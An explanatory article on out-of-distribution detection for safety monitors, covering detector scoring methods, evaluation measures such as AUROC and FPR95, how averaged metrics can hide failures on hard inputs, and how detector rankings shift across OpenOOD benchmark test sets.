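# Out-of-distribution detection for safety monitors: how detectors are ranked and why the hardest inputs are often missed

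## What is an out-of-distribution input, and what does a safety monitor do about it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of noticing when a machine-learning model receives an input unlike the data it learned from. A trained classifier returns an answer for any input of the right size, even a meaningless one, and its wrong answers often come with high confidence. Engineers therefore add a safety monitor, which watches the model at run time and rejects or reports inputs or outputs it classifies as unsafe. In many designs, an OOD detector makes that classification. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the task's name to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016).

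A classifier trained on photographs of traffic signs might receive a photograph of a cat from the car's camera. The network converts the pixels, layer by layer, into a shorter list of numbers called the feature vector (512 numbers in ResNet-18, a common small image network). The last layer converts the feature vector into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Because the classifier has no class for cats, all the probability goes to traffic signs, and "yield" might get 0.9. Without a monitor, the car would then respond as if there were a yield sign.

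The detector uses the same feature vector or logits to compute a single number, the detector score. From here on, a higher score always means a more unusual input. If the score is below a threshold, the monitor lets the label through. If the score is above it, the monitor discards the label and hands over to a fallback, such as a slower driving mode. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous driving case in which the fallback is a human driver.

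The threshold can be set from ordinary data alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) scores every item in a reference set of size $n$, sorts the scores in ascending order, and uses the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$ as the threshold. With 10,000 photographs of traffic signs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 9,500th score, and 500 ordinary signs score above it. The method is appealing largely because it needs no out-of-distribution examples. Nobody can collect a fair sample of everything that isn't a traffic sign. Guard models for language models, by contrast, learn from labelled examples of unsafe conversations.

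An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) represent the two sources as probability distributions over images, $P$ for the training source and $Q$ for the other. Test images are drawn from a mixture of the two, and the detector has to tell which distribution each image came from. A miss is an OOD input that the detector accepts, such as a cat that the car classifies as a yield sign. A false alarm is an ID input that the detector flags, such as an ordinary stop sign.

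Many papers define the score as confidence, which is high for familiar inputs, and count ID inputs as the "positive" class. The "false positive rate" of Liang and colleagues is therefore the detector's miss rate, the share of OOD inputs it accepts. The formulas below have their signs reversed where necessary.

### New classes, changed conditions, deliberate manipulation

Everybody agrees that the cat is OOD, but other inputs are less clear. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) sorts the test sets in the literature by what makes their inputs OOD.

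Some test sets contain classes that were absent from training, which the field calls novelty. The classifier cannot label these inputs correctly because the right class is not one of its possible outputs. Testers usually take such inputs from a second dataset whose classes don't overlap with the first's, or they withhold a few classes during training and add them to the test.

Other out-of-distribution inputs contain familiar classes under changed conditions, which is called covariate shift. Examples include a stop sign in heavy snow or one captured by a failing sensor. A correct answer exists, and the classifier may well give it. Testers mostly create covariate shift by adding noise, blur or brightness to ordinary test images, though one group that Guérin and colleagues cite trained on sunny road images and took rainy and snowy ones from YouTube.

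Finally, in deliberate manipulation, an attacker changes the input, preferably too slightly for a human to notice, so that the model fails with high confidence. Malicious intent separates this from covariate shift.

Lu and colleagues define OOD inputs more narrowly, as those outside the training categories, which makes the snow-covered stop sign in-distribution. Guérin and colleagues count anything from a different distribution, so the snowy sign may well be OOD. The definition matters in practice because a monitor that rejects every sign with snow on it keeps the car off the road for much of the winter, including on days when the classifier would have read every sign correctly.

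### How detectors turn an input into a score

*Maximum softmax probability.* This is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. Write $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for the logits of an input $x$ over $K$ classes. The softmax probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},$$

and the score is $-\max_i p_i(x)$, so an input is unusual when even its best class gets a low probability. The probabilities themselves are poor measures of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the winning digit got 91% on average. They blame the exponential, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. The score can still work as a ranking, because it only needs real digits to get more than noise does.

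*Energy.* Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. In a classifier with two classes, logits of 12 and 5 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 7 and 0, with 0.999 for the first class both times. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a score that keeps the size:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T},$$

where $T$ is a temperature, often simply 1. The energy is about −12 for the first pair of logits and about −7 for the second, and the higher value marks the more unusual input. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of images from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. A CIFAR-10 image and a house number from another dataset, SVHN, got top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which are hard to tell apart, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The pair illustrates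 the mechanism and shouldn't carry more weight than that. Over the whole of SVHN, energy beat the softmax score on one of the paper's three measures and came out slightly behind on the other two.

*Mahalanobis distance.* Other detectors skip the logits and ask where the feature vector lies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run the training set through the network, average the feature vectors of each class $c$ to get a centre $\mu_c$, and estimate one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all the classes together. The score of an input with feature vector $z$ is its distance to the closest centre:

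$$\min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance gives a deviation more weight in directions where the training features vary less. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the Gaussian assumption on feature vectors from a trained network and found that it did not hold. Their own score makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They scale every feature vector to length 1, measure the distance from the new input's vector to each stored training vector, and use the distance to the $k$-th closest as the score. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, they used $k = 50$. With a large $k$, one stray training example nearby is not enough to make an input look familiar.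 The drawback is that the detector must store the training set's feature vectors and search them for every new input.

*Likelihood and reconstruction error.* A generative model, trained to model the data themselves, can assign each input a probability density $p(x)$, and $-\log p(x)$ is a natural choice of score, though it has worked less well than expected. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that likelihoods alone cannot identify the training set or inputs like it, and that the models seemed to capture low-level statistics of the images more than their content. Such models can also be used for reconstruction. A network learns to rebuild training inputs from a compressed or noisy version, and the score is the difference between the input and its rebuilt copy. This method assumes that a network trained on traffic signs will rebuild a cat poorly. If it rebuilds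 cats just as well, the score cannot separate them from traffic signs.

### Where the line runs

To test any of these scores, someone has to decide which inputs are OOD. Guérin and colleagues show how awkward that decision is by brightening the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and recording how often a ResNet-34 classifier was still right.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original images) | 0.937 |
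| 2 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.379 |

The accuracy falls at every step, but nothing in the series marks the point where the images stop being in-distribution. If an evaluator draws the line just below factor 2, a perfect OOD detector rejects the factor 2 images, even though the classifier gets four out of five of them right. If the line is just above factor 3, the detector accepts the factor 3 images, and the classifier gets 45% of those wrong. Even at factor 4, the classifier is nearly four times as accurate as random guessing among ten classes. The label itself also becomes doubtful at some point, since a photograph of a dog can get so washed out that it's unclear whether it still shows a dog. Guérin and colleagues had to pick a value for their later experiments, and they picked 3.

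The line can be made less arbitrary in several ways, but each has a drawback. One benchmark for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, kept only images that two annotators had independently labelled OOD. Guérin and colleagues object that images people find difficult are not necessarily difficult for a network. They also consider defining a set of images as OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a fixed value. This definition is unambiguous once the value is chosen, but it applies to whole sets and depends on the classifier, whereas a monitor has to assess one image at a time. Guérin and colleagues prefer to judge monitors by how well they detect the classifier's mistakes, a task they call out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection.

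Whether an input lies inside the convex hull of the training data is a poor test of whether it is in-distribution, because ordinary test images lie outside the hull. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, like a rubber band around pins on a board, and every point inside it is a weighted average of the original points. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, checked every test image of CIFAR-10 and of the handwritten-digit set MNIST, and all of them lay outside the hull of their training set. For CIFAR-10, he repeated the check on the 64 features that a trained network computes just before its classification layer and got the same result.

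The cause is the number of dimensions. A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training example in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has a great many directions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows this by selecting a few coordinates at random from a pretrained network's 512 features. The training hull contains 92% of CIFAR test images with 10 coordinates, 21% with 20, and none with 30. More data would hardly help. The paper cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball, which says that for large $d$ about $2^{d/2}/d$ examples are needed before the hull is likely to contain a new point. At $d = 100$, that is about 11 trillion examples.

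Test images lie outside the hull of the training data but fairly close to it. Yousefzadeh found that the farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units of pixel distance from the hull, while two training images are on average 4,838 units apart. He notes that random points would lie much farther out. Closeness is a matter of degree, so again somebody has to choose a cut-off.

Researchers get around this by convention. They count the held-out test split of the training dataset as in-distribution, because it came from the same source, and count whatever data they chose for comparison as OOD. Guérin and colleagues point out that only the training examples are indisputably in-distribution. A detector that accepted only those would be useless, since it would reject every new photograph of a stop sign. Any working detector has to accept a region of feature space larger than the one its training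 examples fill, whether it defines that region with a distance threshold or, as box monitors do, with boxes around the training feature vectors. The detector will miss any OOD input whose features fall in the extra space.

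## How are detectors scored, and what can a single number hide?

To rank two detectors, a tester runs both on the same ID and OOD inputs and counts the errors. The counts depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more OOD inputs but raises more false alarms, so the detector that ranks first at one threshold can rank second at another. Most papers avoid choosing a threshold by summarising performance across all thresholds in one number.

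### The ROC curve and the area under it

Every threshold $\tau$ gives two rates:

$$\mathrm{FA}(\tau) = \text{share of ID inputs with } s(x) > \tau, \qquad \mathrm{Det}(\tau) = \text{share of OOD inputs with } s(x) > \tau.$$

FA is the false-alarm rate and Det is the detection rate, so the miss rate is $1 - \mathrm{Det}$. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots Det against FA as the threshold falls. It starts at (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. AUROC is the area under the curve.

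For example, suppose four ID inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four OOD inputs score 2.5, 5, 6 and 7. As the threshold falls past 7, 6 and 5, the detector catches three OOD inputs without a false alarm, so the curve rises to a detection rate of 0.75. Passing 4 and 3 adds two false alarms, which moves the curve right to FA = 0.5. At 2.5 the detector catches the last OOD input, and the curve reaches the top and stays there. The area under the curve is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875.

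Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 16 ways to pair an OOD input with an ID input. The OOD inputs at 5, 6 and 7 outscore all four ID inputs, which makes 12 pairs in the right order. The one at 2.5 outscores 1 and 2 but not 3 and 4, which adds two more. That is 14 out of 16, or 0.875. The two methods always agree, because the curve moves right once for each ID input, and its height at that moment is the share of OOD inputs that score higher. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the general form, in which a tie counts one half:

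$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(O) > s(I)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(s(O) = s(I)\big),$$

where $O$ is a random OOD input and $I$ a random ID input. Guessing gets 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by a thousand doesn't change it. This lets testers compare detectors whose scores are on different scales, such as one that gives an input an energy of −7 and another that gives it a nearest-neighbour distance of 0.3. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) calls ID inputs "positive", while other papers use that label for OOD inputs. Switching the label doesn't change the AUROC if the sign of the score is flipped too, because the same pairs are still ranked correctly.

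### FPR95 has two opposite meanings

A deployed monitor runs at one threshold, so papers usually also report an error rate at a single threshold, most often FPR95, the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which class is treated as positive.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, a benchmark and codebase for comparing detectors, count ID inputs as positive. They pick the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs and report the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. Their FPR95 is a miss rate. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use OOD detection to screen prompts for a language model, with harmful prompts as the OOD inputs. They pick the threshold that catches 95% of harmful prompts and report the share of safe prompts that it flags. Their FPR95 is a false-alarm rate. In symbols,

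$$\text{OpenOOD: } 1 - \mathrm{Det}(\tau) \text{ where } \mathrm{FA}(\tau) = 0.05; \qquad \text{Trust The Typical: } \mathrm{FA}(\tau) \text{ where } \mathrm{Det}(\tau) = 0.95.$$

Ganguly and colleagues report an FPR95 of 2.0% on OffensEval, one of their hate-speech test sets. This means the detector flags 2.0% of safe prompts when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. The other 5% of harmful prompts get through. Someone used to image papers would take the 2.0% to be the share of harmful prompts that get through.

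The two versions can rank detectors in opposite orders. For example, a detector with a blind spot might score 10% of the OOD inputs below every ID input and the rest above. An oversensitive detector might score 10% of the ID inputs above every OOD input and the rest below.

| | AUROC | OOD accepted when 95% of ID is accepted | ID flagged when 95% of OOD is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot detector | 0.90 | 10% | 100% |
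| Oversensitive detector | 0.90 | 100% | 10% |

AUROC cannot separate the two, and each version of FPR95 makes a different one look hopeless.

Papers are not careful about how they define FPR95. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to OpenOOD, makes OOD the positive class, which, taken literally, reverses the meaning of FPR95. So a paper that says it follows OpenOOD still hasn't specified which meaning it uses. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, also calls OOD positive but measures the error when 95% of the *ID* data is correctly classified. *GOLD* (2025), on graph data, gives both meanings in one paragraph.

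Clearer notation would remove the ambiguity in FPR95. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) writes FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, which is ugly but makes clear that the 95% refers to in-distribution inputs. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) fixes the false-alarm rate at N% and reports the share of OOD inputs caught. At N = 5, that share is one minus the FPR95 used in most image papers. Below, unless stated otherwise, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted when 95% of in-distribution inputs are accepted.

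### Precision and recall

An operator who gets an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. Recall is another name for the detection rate. The precision-recall curve plots one against the other, and the area under it, AUPR, is commonly computed as an average with one term for each of the $m$ OOD inputs:

$$\mathrm{AUPR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{precision with the threshold just below } s(o_j).$$

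For the eight inputs above, the precision is 1 at the OOD scores 7, 6 and 5. At 2.5, the detector flags six inputs, four of them OOD, so the precision is 0.667. The average of these four precisions, the AUPR, is 0.917. If we replace each ID input with ten copies of itself, the detector flags 20 ID inputs and the four OOD ones at 2.5, and the AUPR drops to 0.79. The AUROC is still 0.875, because the share of correctly ordered pairs has not changed.

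*What Information Matters?* (2026) therefore recommends AUPR when OOD inputs are rare, because AUROC can then look too optimistic. That's fair, but the correction only works if the test set has about the same proportion of OOD inputs as the real world. In benchmarks, that proportion depends on the sizes of the available datasets. The 2022 version of OpenOOD, for example, pairs the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with about 35,000 scene photographs from the Places365 dataset. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of positive inputs, so guessing on that pair would score 0.78 with OOD as the positive class and 0.22 with ID. Yang and colleagues report AUPR with ID as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* computes both and reports their harmonic mean, which treats the two classes alike but is hard to interpret as a property of any alarm.

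AUROC and AUPR can also disagree about which detector is better. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on reinforcement learning, where an agent acts step by step in a simulated environment. A detector called Lyapunov divergence got an AUROC of 0.539 and an AUPR of 0.530, while another called CUSUM got 0.495 and 0.556. CUSUM has the higher AUPR even though its AUROC is lower and slightly worse than guessing. Both detectors are so close to chance that the reversal may be noise, but a leaderboard would still have to rank one above the other.

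### AUROC is an average over the OOD inputs

Suppose that the OOD test set consists of several parts, and that part $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of the inputs. To draw a random OOD input, one can first draw a part with probability $w_k$ and then an input from that part. The probability of a correctly ordered pair splits up accordingly:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \sum_k w_k\, \mathrm{AUROC}_k,$$

where $\mathrm{AUROC}_k$ compares part $k$ with all the ID inputs. Nothing in this step depends on the detector or the data. A part with a small share has a small influence, however badly the detector does on it.

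In the traffic-sign example, suppose 95% of the OOD test images are easy, such as cats, and the other 5% are hard, such as road signs from a country whose signs were absent from the classifier's training data.

| | Easy 95% | Hard 5% | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.954 |
| Detector B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.940 |

Detector A ranks first, but given a foreign sign and an ordinary one, it scores the ordinary sign higher nine times out of ten. Reversing its score would work better for the foreign signs. Even if A's AUROC on the hard images were zero, its overall AUROC would be 0.949, still ahead of B's. B takes the lead only when hard images make up more than about 6.6% of the OOD test set.

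The formula also shows how much a good total guarantees. If the whole test set has AUROC $a$, then a part with share $w$ can have an AUROC as low as

$$1 - \frac{1-a}{w},$$

or zero if that is negative. The lowest value occurs when the detector is perfect on everything else. With a total of 0.99, any part that makes up 5% of the OOD inputs has an AUROC of at least 0.8. For a part that makes up 1%, the total guarantees nothing at all.

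Small gains in a total score are therefore hard to interpret. A rise from 99.2% to 99.4% may well be worthless, but it could also come from a 20-point gain on the hardest 1% of inputs, which a safety engineer would value highly. Yang and colleagues say that such a rise is no longer considered valuable on benchmarks with scores above 99%, but the total score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

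FPR95 averages in the same way. Its threshold depends only on the ID inputs, so the overall miss rate is the weighted average of the miss rates on the easy and hard images. Suppose A misses 1% of the easy images and all of the hard ones, while B misses 10% of each. A's FPR95 is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95% and B's is 10%, so A ranks first again.

The version in *Trust The Typical* is arguably worse, because it lets the detector miss 5% of the OOD inputs without affecting the result. If the hard images make up 5% of those inputs and have the lowest scores, the reported number is the same whether the detector narrowly misses them or ranks them below every ID input. AUPR does little to reveal the difference, since it averages one term per OOD input and the hard images supply only 5% of the terms.

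Published results contain milder cases of the same thing. Zhang and colleagues test detectors for ImageNet on two near-OOD and three far-OOD datasets and report the average AUROC for each group, in percent. The nearest-neighbour detector gets 71.10 near and 90.18 far, and maximum softmax probability gets 76.02 and 85.23. If all five datasets count equally, the nearest-neighbour detector has the higher average, 82.5 to 81.5, even though it is five points behind on the inputs that most resemble the training data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers of the network gets 46.3 near and 66.0 far. Its average over all six datasets is about 59, which is weak but better than the 50 expected from guessing, even though its near-OOD score is below 50.

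The weights in these averages are arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues weight the two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet equally, though SSB-hard has 49,000 images and NINCO has 5,879. If they had pooled the images, SSB-hard would have had 89% of the weight in the near-OOD score.

AUROC also averages over the ID inputs, so it can hide a group of ordinary inputs that get nearly all the false alarms, such as stop signs at dusk. It also leaves out some failures. An object detector first draws boxes around the objects it finds, and a monitor then scores the boxes. An unknown object without a box gets no score, so it is not in any of the pairs that AUROC averages over. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that AUROC and FPR95 cannot count these missed objects, and adds measures from open-set object detection that do.

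### What the alternatives cost

Reporting a separate score for each part of the test set, as *OpenOOD v1.5* does with its near and far columns, would have exposed detector A's weakness. But evaluators have to know which inputs are hard before they can report them separately, and each column is still an average that can hide failures on the hardest inputs within it.

One way around this is to define the parts by the detector's own scores. Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Galil and colleagues (2023) that uses the scores to sort images from ImageNet-21K, a larger relative of ImageNet, into groups of increasing difficulty, then reports the AUROC across the groups. A's foreign signs would end up among the most difficult images without anyone having labelled them. Zhang and colleagues object that nearly all of ImageNet-21K has to be scored for each detector, and that the same difficulty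 group contains different images for different detectors, which makes comparisons ambiguous. This ambiguity is a real problem for a leaderboard, but it seems less of a problem for an engineer who has already picked a detector and wants to know how it fails.

A tester can also rank detectors by their lowest AUROC on any part, which is 0.10 for A and 0.94 for B. Testers who deliberately search for missed inputs go further and report a worst-case AUROC. But in a part with only 50 images, a single mislabelled one can shift the AUROC by up to 0.02, and each small part a tester adds makes it more likely that the minimum is low by chance. Ranking by the minimum also ignores how well a detector does on the other parts.

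Partial AUROC restricts the area to false-alarm rates that an operator would tolerate, say up to $\alpha = 0.05$:

$$\mathrm{pAUROC}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{Det}\; d\,\mathrm{FA}.$$

Partial AUROC separates the two detectors that AUROC could not. The blind-spot detector gets 0.9 and the oversensitive one gets 0. However, the tester has to choose $\alpha$, and the result depends on less data. With 10,000 ID inputs, only the 500 with the highest scores affect it. Guessing gets 0.025 instead of AUROC's 0.5. More importantly, partial AUROC is still a weighted average over the parts of the OOD test set, so it gives the hard 5% no extra weight.

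Humblot-Renaux and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & Co. for Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance*, have a different complaint, which is that the usual measures pay little attention to the threshold. Suppose that one detector gives every ID input 0.10 and every OOD input 0.90, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Both have a perfect AUROC. With the second detector, a threshold that is off by a few hundredths ruins everything. They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds between 0 and 1, for scores that lie in that range or that the tester has rescaled to it:

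$$\mathrm{AUTC} = \frac12\int_0^1 \big[\mathrm{FA}(\tau) + 1 - \mathrm{Det}(\tau)\big]\, d\tau = \frac12\Big(1 - \big(\bar s_{\mathrm{OOD}} - \bar s_{\mathrm{ID}}\big)\Big).$$

Lower values are better. The right-hand side follows because the area under $\mathrm{FA}(\tau)$ is the mean ID score and the area under $\mathrm{Det}(\tau)$ is the mean OOD score. The widely separated scores get 0.10 and the closely spaced ones get 0.49.

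So AUTC depends only on the gap between two means, which makes it sensitive to the scale of the scores. If the eight scores from the start of the section are rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1, the AUTC is 0.28. If the top OOD score is changed from 7 to 70 before rescaling, the AUTC worsens to 0.37, even though the only change is a stronger indication that an OOD input is OOD. This happens because the extreme value squeezes all the other scores together. AUTC also gives the hard part no extra influence, since that part contributes 5% of the mean. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding that discusses AUTC, adds that AUTC doesn't measure whether the model classifies the ID inputs correctly.

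In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out that the usual evaluation counts a false alarm whenever a detector flags an ordinary photograph, even if the classifier mislabelled the photograph and the detector was right to flag it. Like Guérin and colleagues, they would judge a detector by how well it catches the classifier's mistakes, including those on images with noise or an unusual style.

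Detector rankings can change considerably depending on whether misclassified images count as in-distribution (ID). Zhu and colleagues compared maximum softmax probability with GradNorm, a detector based on the network's gradients, on an ImageNet classifier and four OOD datasets. With all the validation images as the ID set, the softmax baseline's FPR95 was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's. With only the correctly classified images as ID, it was 16.55% better. This is probably because misclassified images tend to have low softmax confidence. A threshold that accepts 95% of all the ID images must be low enough to accept many of them, so it also accepts OOD images with similar scores. After tests on 45 classifiers and eight datasets, Zhu and colleagues conclude that recent progress may be overestimated.

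The drawback is that the right answer for each image now depends on the classifier, so each of the 45 classifiers has its own set of right answers. A higher score might come from a better detector or from a classifier whose mistakes are easier to spot. This dependence on the classifier brings the evaluation closer to what a safety monitor is for, but it also makes the scores less useful for comparing detectors across papers.

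These measures also leave out detection latency, the consequences of errors and the computing power required, which Lu and colleagues list among the practical criteria. Latency matters because a correct warning is of little use to a car that has already passed the junction. Zhang and colleagues timed the detectors on batches of 200 images and found that some added almost nothing to the network's running time, while others were slower by orders of magnitude.

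### Why AUROC remains the standard

AUROC is the standard measure on the OpenOOD leaderboard. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) defends it on the grounds that the choice of threshold can't bias the result. This matters because each group would otherwise pick the threshold that suits its own detector. *OOD-RL-Bench* recommends a version of AUROC as its main threshold-free measure. This version compares scores from the same moment of an episode, so a detector gets no credit for a score that merely drifts over time. AUROC also doesn't depend on the proportion of OOD inputs, as AUPR does, or on the units of the score, as AUTC does. Partial AUROC depends on a cut-off, which would have to be the same in two papers for their results to be comparable.

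*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that the score with the highest possible AUROC is the likelihood ratio $p_{\mathrm{ood}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{id}}(x)$, which measures how much more probable an input is under the OOD source than under the ID source. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this score also has the highest detection rate at every false-alarm rate for that OOD source.

The qualification matters, because the tester chooses the source. If the OOD inputs come from several parts, the optimal score is

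$$\sum_k w_k\, \frac{p_k(x)}{p_{\mathrm{id}}(x)},$$

with $p_k$ the density of part $k$. A part with a small share enters the score with a small weight. Where foreign signs look much like ordinary ones, the best detector for a test set with few foreign signs *should* give them low scores and spend its false alarms on other inputs. Detector A may be poor engineering, but a designer who sets out to maximise AUROC on that test set has every reason to build something like it.

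## Which test sets are detectors ranked on, and does the ranking survive a change of test set?

The source of test sets matters if the best detector on one can do poorly on another. Most test sets come from image collections that were free to download. A tester needs thousands of images that are certainly OOD, and taking a whole second dataset with different classes is much quicker than checking images one at a time, because the tester can label every image by the dataset it came from.

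For years, the common test pair was CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the house-number dataset in Liu and colleagues' energy example. Both contain 32-by-32-pixel colour images, so a network trained on one can process the other without resizing, and their classes don't overlap. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) noted that all earlier studies had concentrated on CIFAR, SVHN and the handwritten digits of MNIST.

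A detector's good result on one pair of in-distribution and OOD test sets is weak evidence about its result on any other pair. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list scores for 13 established detectors on CIFAR-10 classifiers. One of them, ODIN, by Liang and colleagues, divides the logits by a temperature and slightly alters each image before it takes the maximum softmax probability. ODIN ranks first when the OOD set is MNIST, with an AUROC of 95.3%, but twelfth when it is SVHN, with 84.6%, even though both sets contain only digits.

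### How OpenOOD assembles its tests

Yang and colleagues replaced the single pair with a fixed list of OOD datasets for each ID dataset. They split each list into near-OOD sets, which differ from the ID data only in their classes, and far-OOD sets, which also differ in style. Zhang and colleagues kept this design in OpenOOD v1.5, and Park and colleagues were still using its test sets in 2026.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues train the classifier on the 50,000 training images. They set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for tuning and use the other 9,000 as ID test images. The near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects, such as bottles and apples. The far-OOD sets are MNIST, SVHN, Textures (surface patterns) and Places365 (scenes). They remove OOD images that overlap with the ID classes, compute an AUROC for each OOD set against the same 9,000 ID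 images, and average the AUROCs separately for the near-OOD and far-OOD groups. They repeat this for three separately trained networks, whereas the 2022 version used one.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from one larger collection, so a detector gets little help from differences in style and has to respond to the objects. Researchers in the neighbouring field of open-set recognition had already kept style constant by splitting one dataset by class, for instance training on six of CIFAR-10's classes and testing on the other four. However, this produces a six-class classifier that is even further from practical use than the original ten-class one.

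ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that it's hard to say what resembles them. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at how well detectors did on each OOD set and put the difficult ones, SSB-hard and NINCO, in the near group. The far group contains Textures, iNaturalist (plants and animals) and OpenImage-O (a mixed collection of photographs). This is a sensible way to separate hard sets from easy ones, but it makes near-OOD harder than far-OOD on ImageNet by construction. Yang and colleagues had earlier listed iNaturalist and OpenImage-O apart from their far-OOD sets, but v1.5 counts both as far.

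When test sets are grouped as near or far by their content, the far sets aren't always easier to detect. With CIFAR-100's photographs of objects as the ID data, maximum softmax probability scores 82.1% on Tiny ImageNet, which contains photographs of other objects, but only 76.1% on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits.

The near and far tests use different OOD sets. The full-spectrum test in v1.5 keeps those sets and adds ID images that show the ImageNet classes under changed conditions, which the detector must accept. Zhang and colleagues draw 10,000 of these images from ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of image corruption at 5 strengths each, sampling evenly from the 75 combinations. They also add ImageNet-R, which shows the classes in other styles, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs.

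Zhang and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurry dog unknown, and that rejecting it does the same harm as rejecting every snowy stop sign. Both points are fair. But full-spectrum detection is an odd goal for a safety monitor, because a perfect detector would accept every input in the enlarged ID set, and their ResNet-50 classifier mislabels 46% of them.

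### Near against far

Park and colleagues reprint the v1.5 scores of the 13 established detectors for each dataset. The table below averages the ImageNet scores within the near and far groups for six of these detectors on a ResNet-50 classifier. Three of the six have not been described yet. ASH sets the small activations in a network layer to zero and simplifies the rest before computing a score. Relative Mahalanobis adjusts the distance to the nearest class centre by a background score from one Gaussian fitted to all the training data. ViM combines the logits with the size of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features.

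| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC, % | Far-OOD AUROC, % |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2 (1st) | 95.7 (1st) |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0 (2nd) | 86.4 (5th) |
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0 (3rd) | 85.2 (6th) |
| Energy | 75.9 (4th) | 89.5 (4th) |
| ViM | 72.1 (5th) | 92.7 (2nd) |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 (6th) | 90.2 (3rd) |

ASH ranks first and energy fourth in both columns. The detectors ranked second and third on near-OOD inputs fall to fifth and sixth on far-OOD inputs, while those ranked fifth and sixth rise to second and third. Choosing between ViM and relative Mahalanobis by their far-OOD scores would lose about five points on near-OOD inputs.

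The near and far rankings agree only weakly across all 13 detectors, not just these six. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.20, where 1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. ASH and ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large activations, come first and second in both columns, and the plain Mahalanobis detector comes last in both. Among the other ten, the correlation is −0.76, so their order nearly reverses. Some of the score gaps are small, and we can't tell from a single ImageNet network how much the scores would vary between training runs. But noise is unlikely to explain gaps of five points or more in opposite directions.

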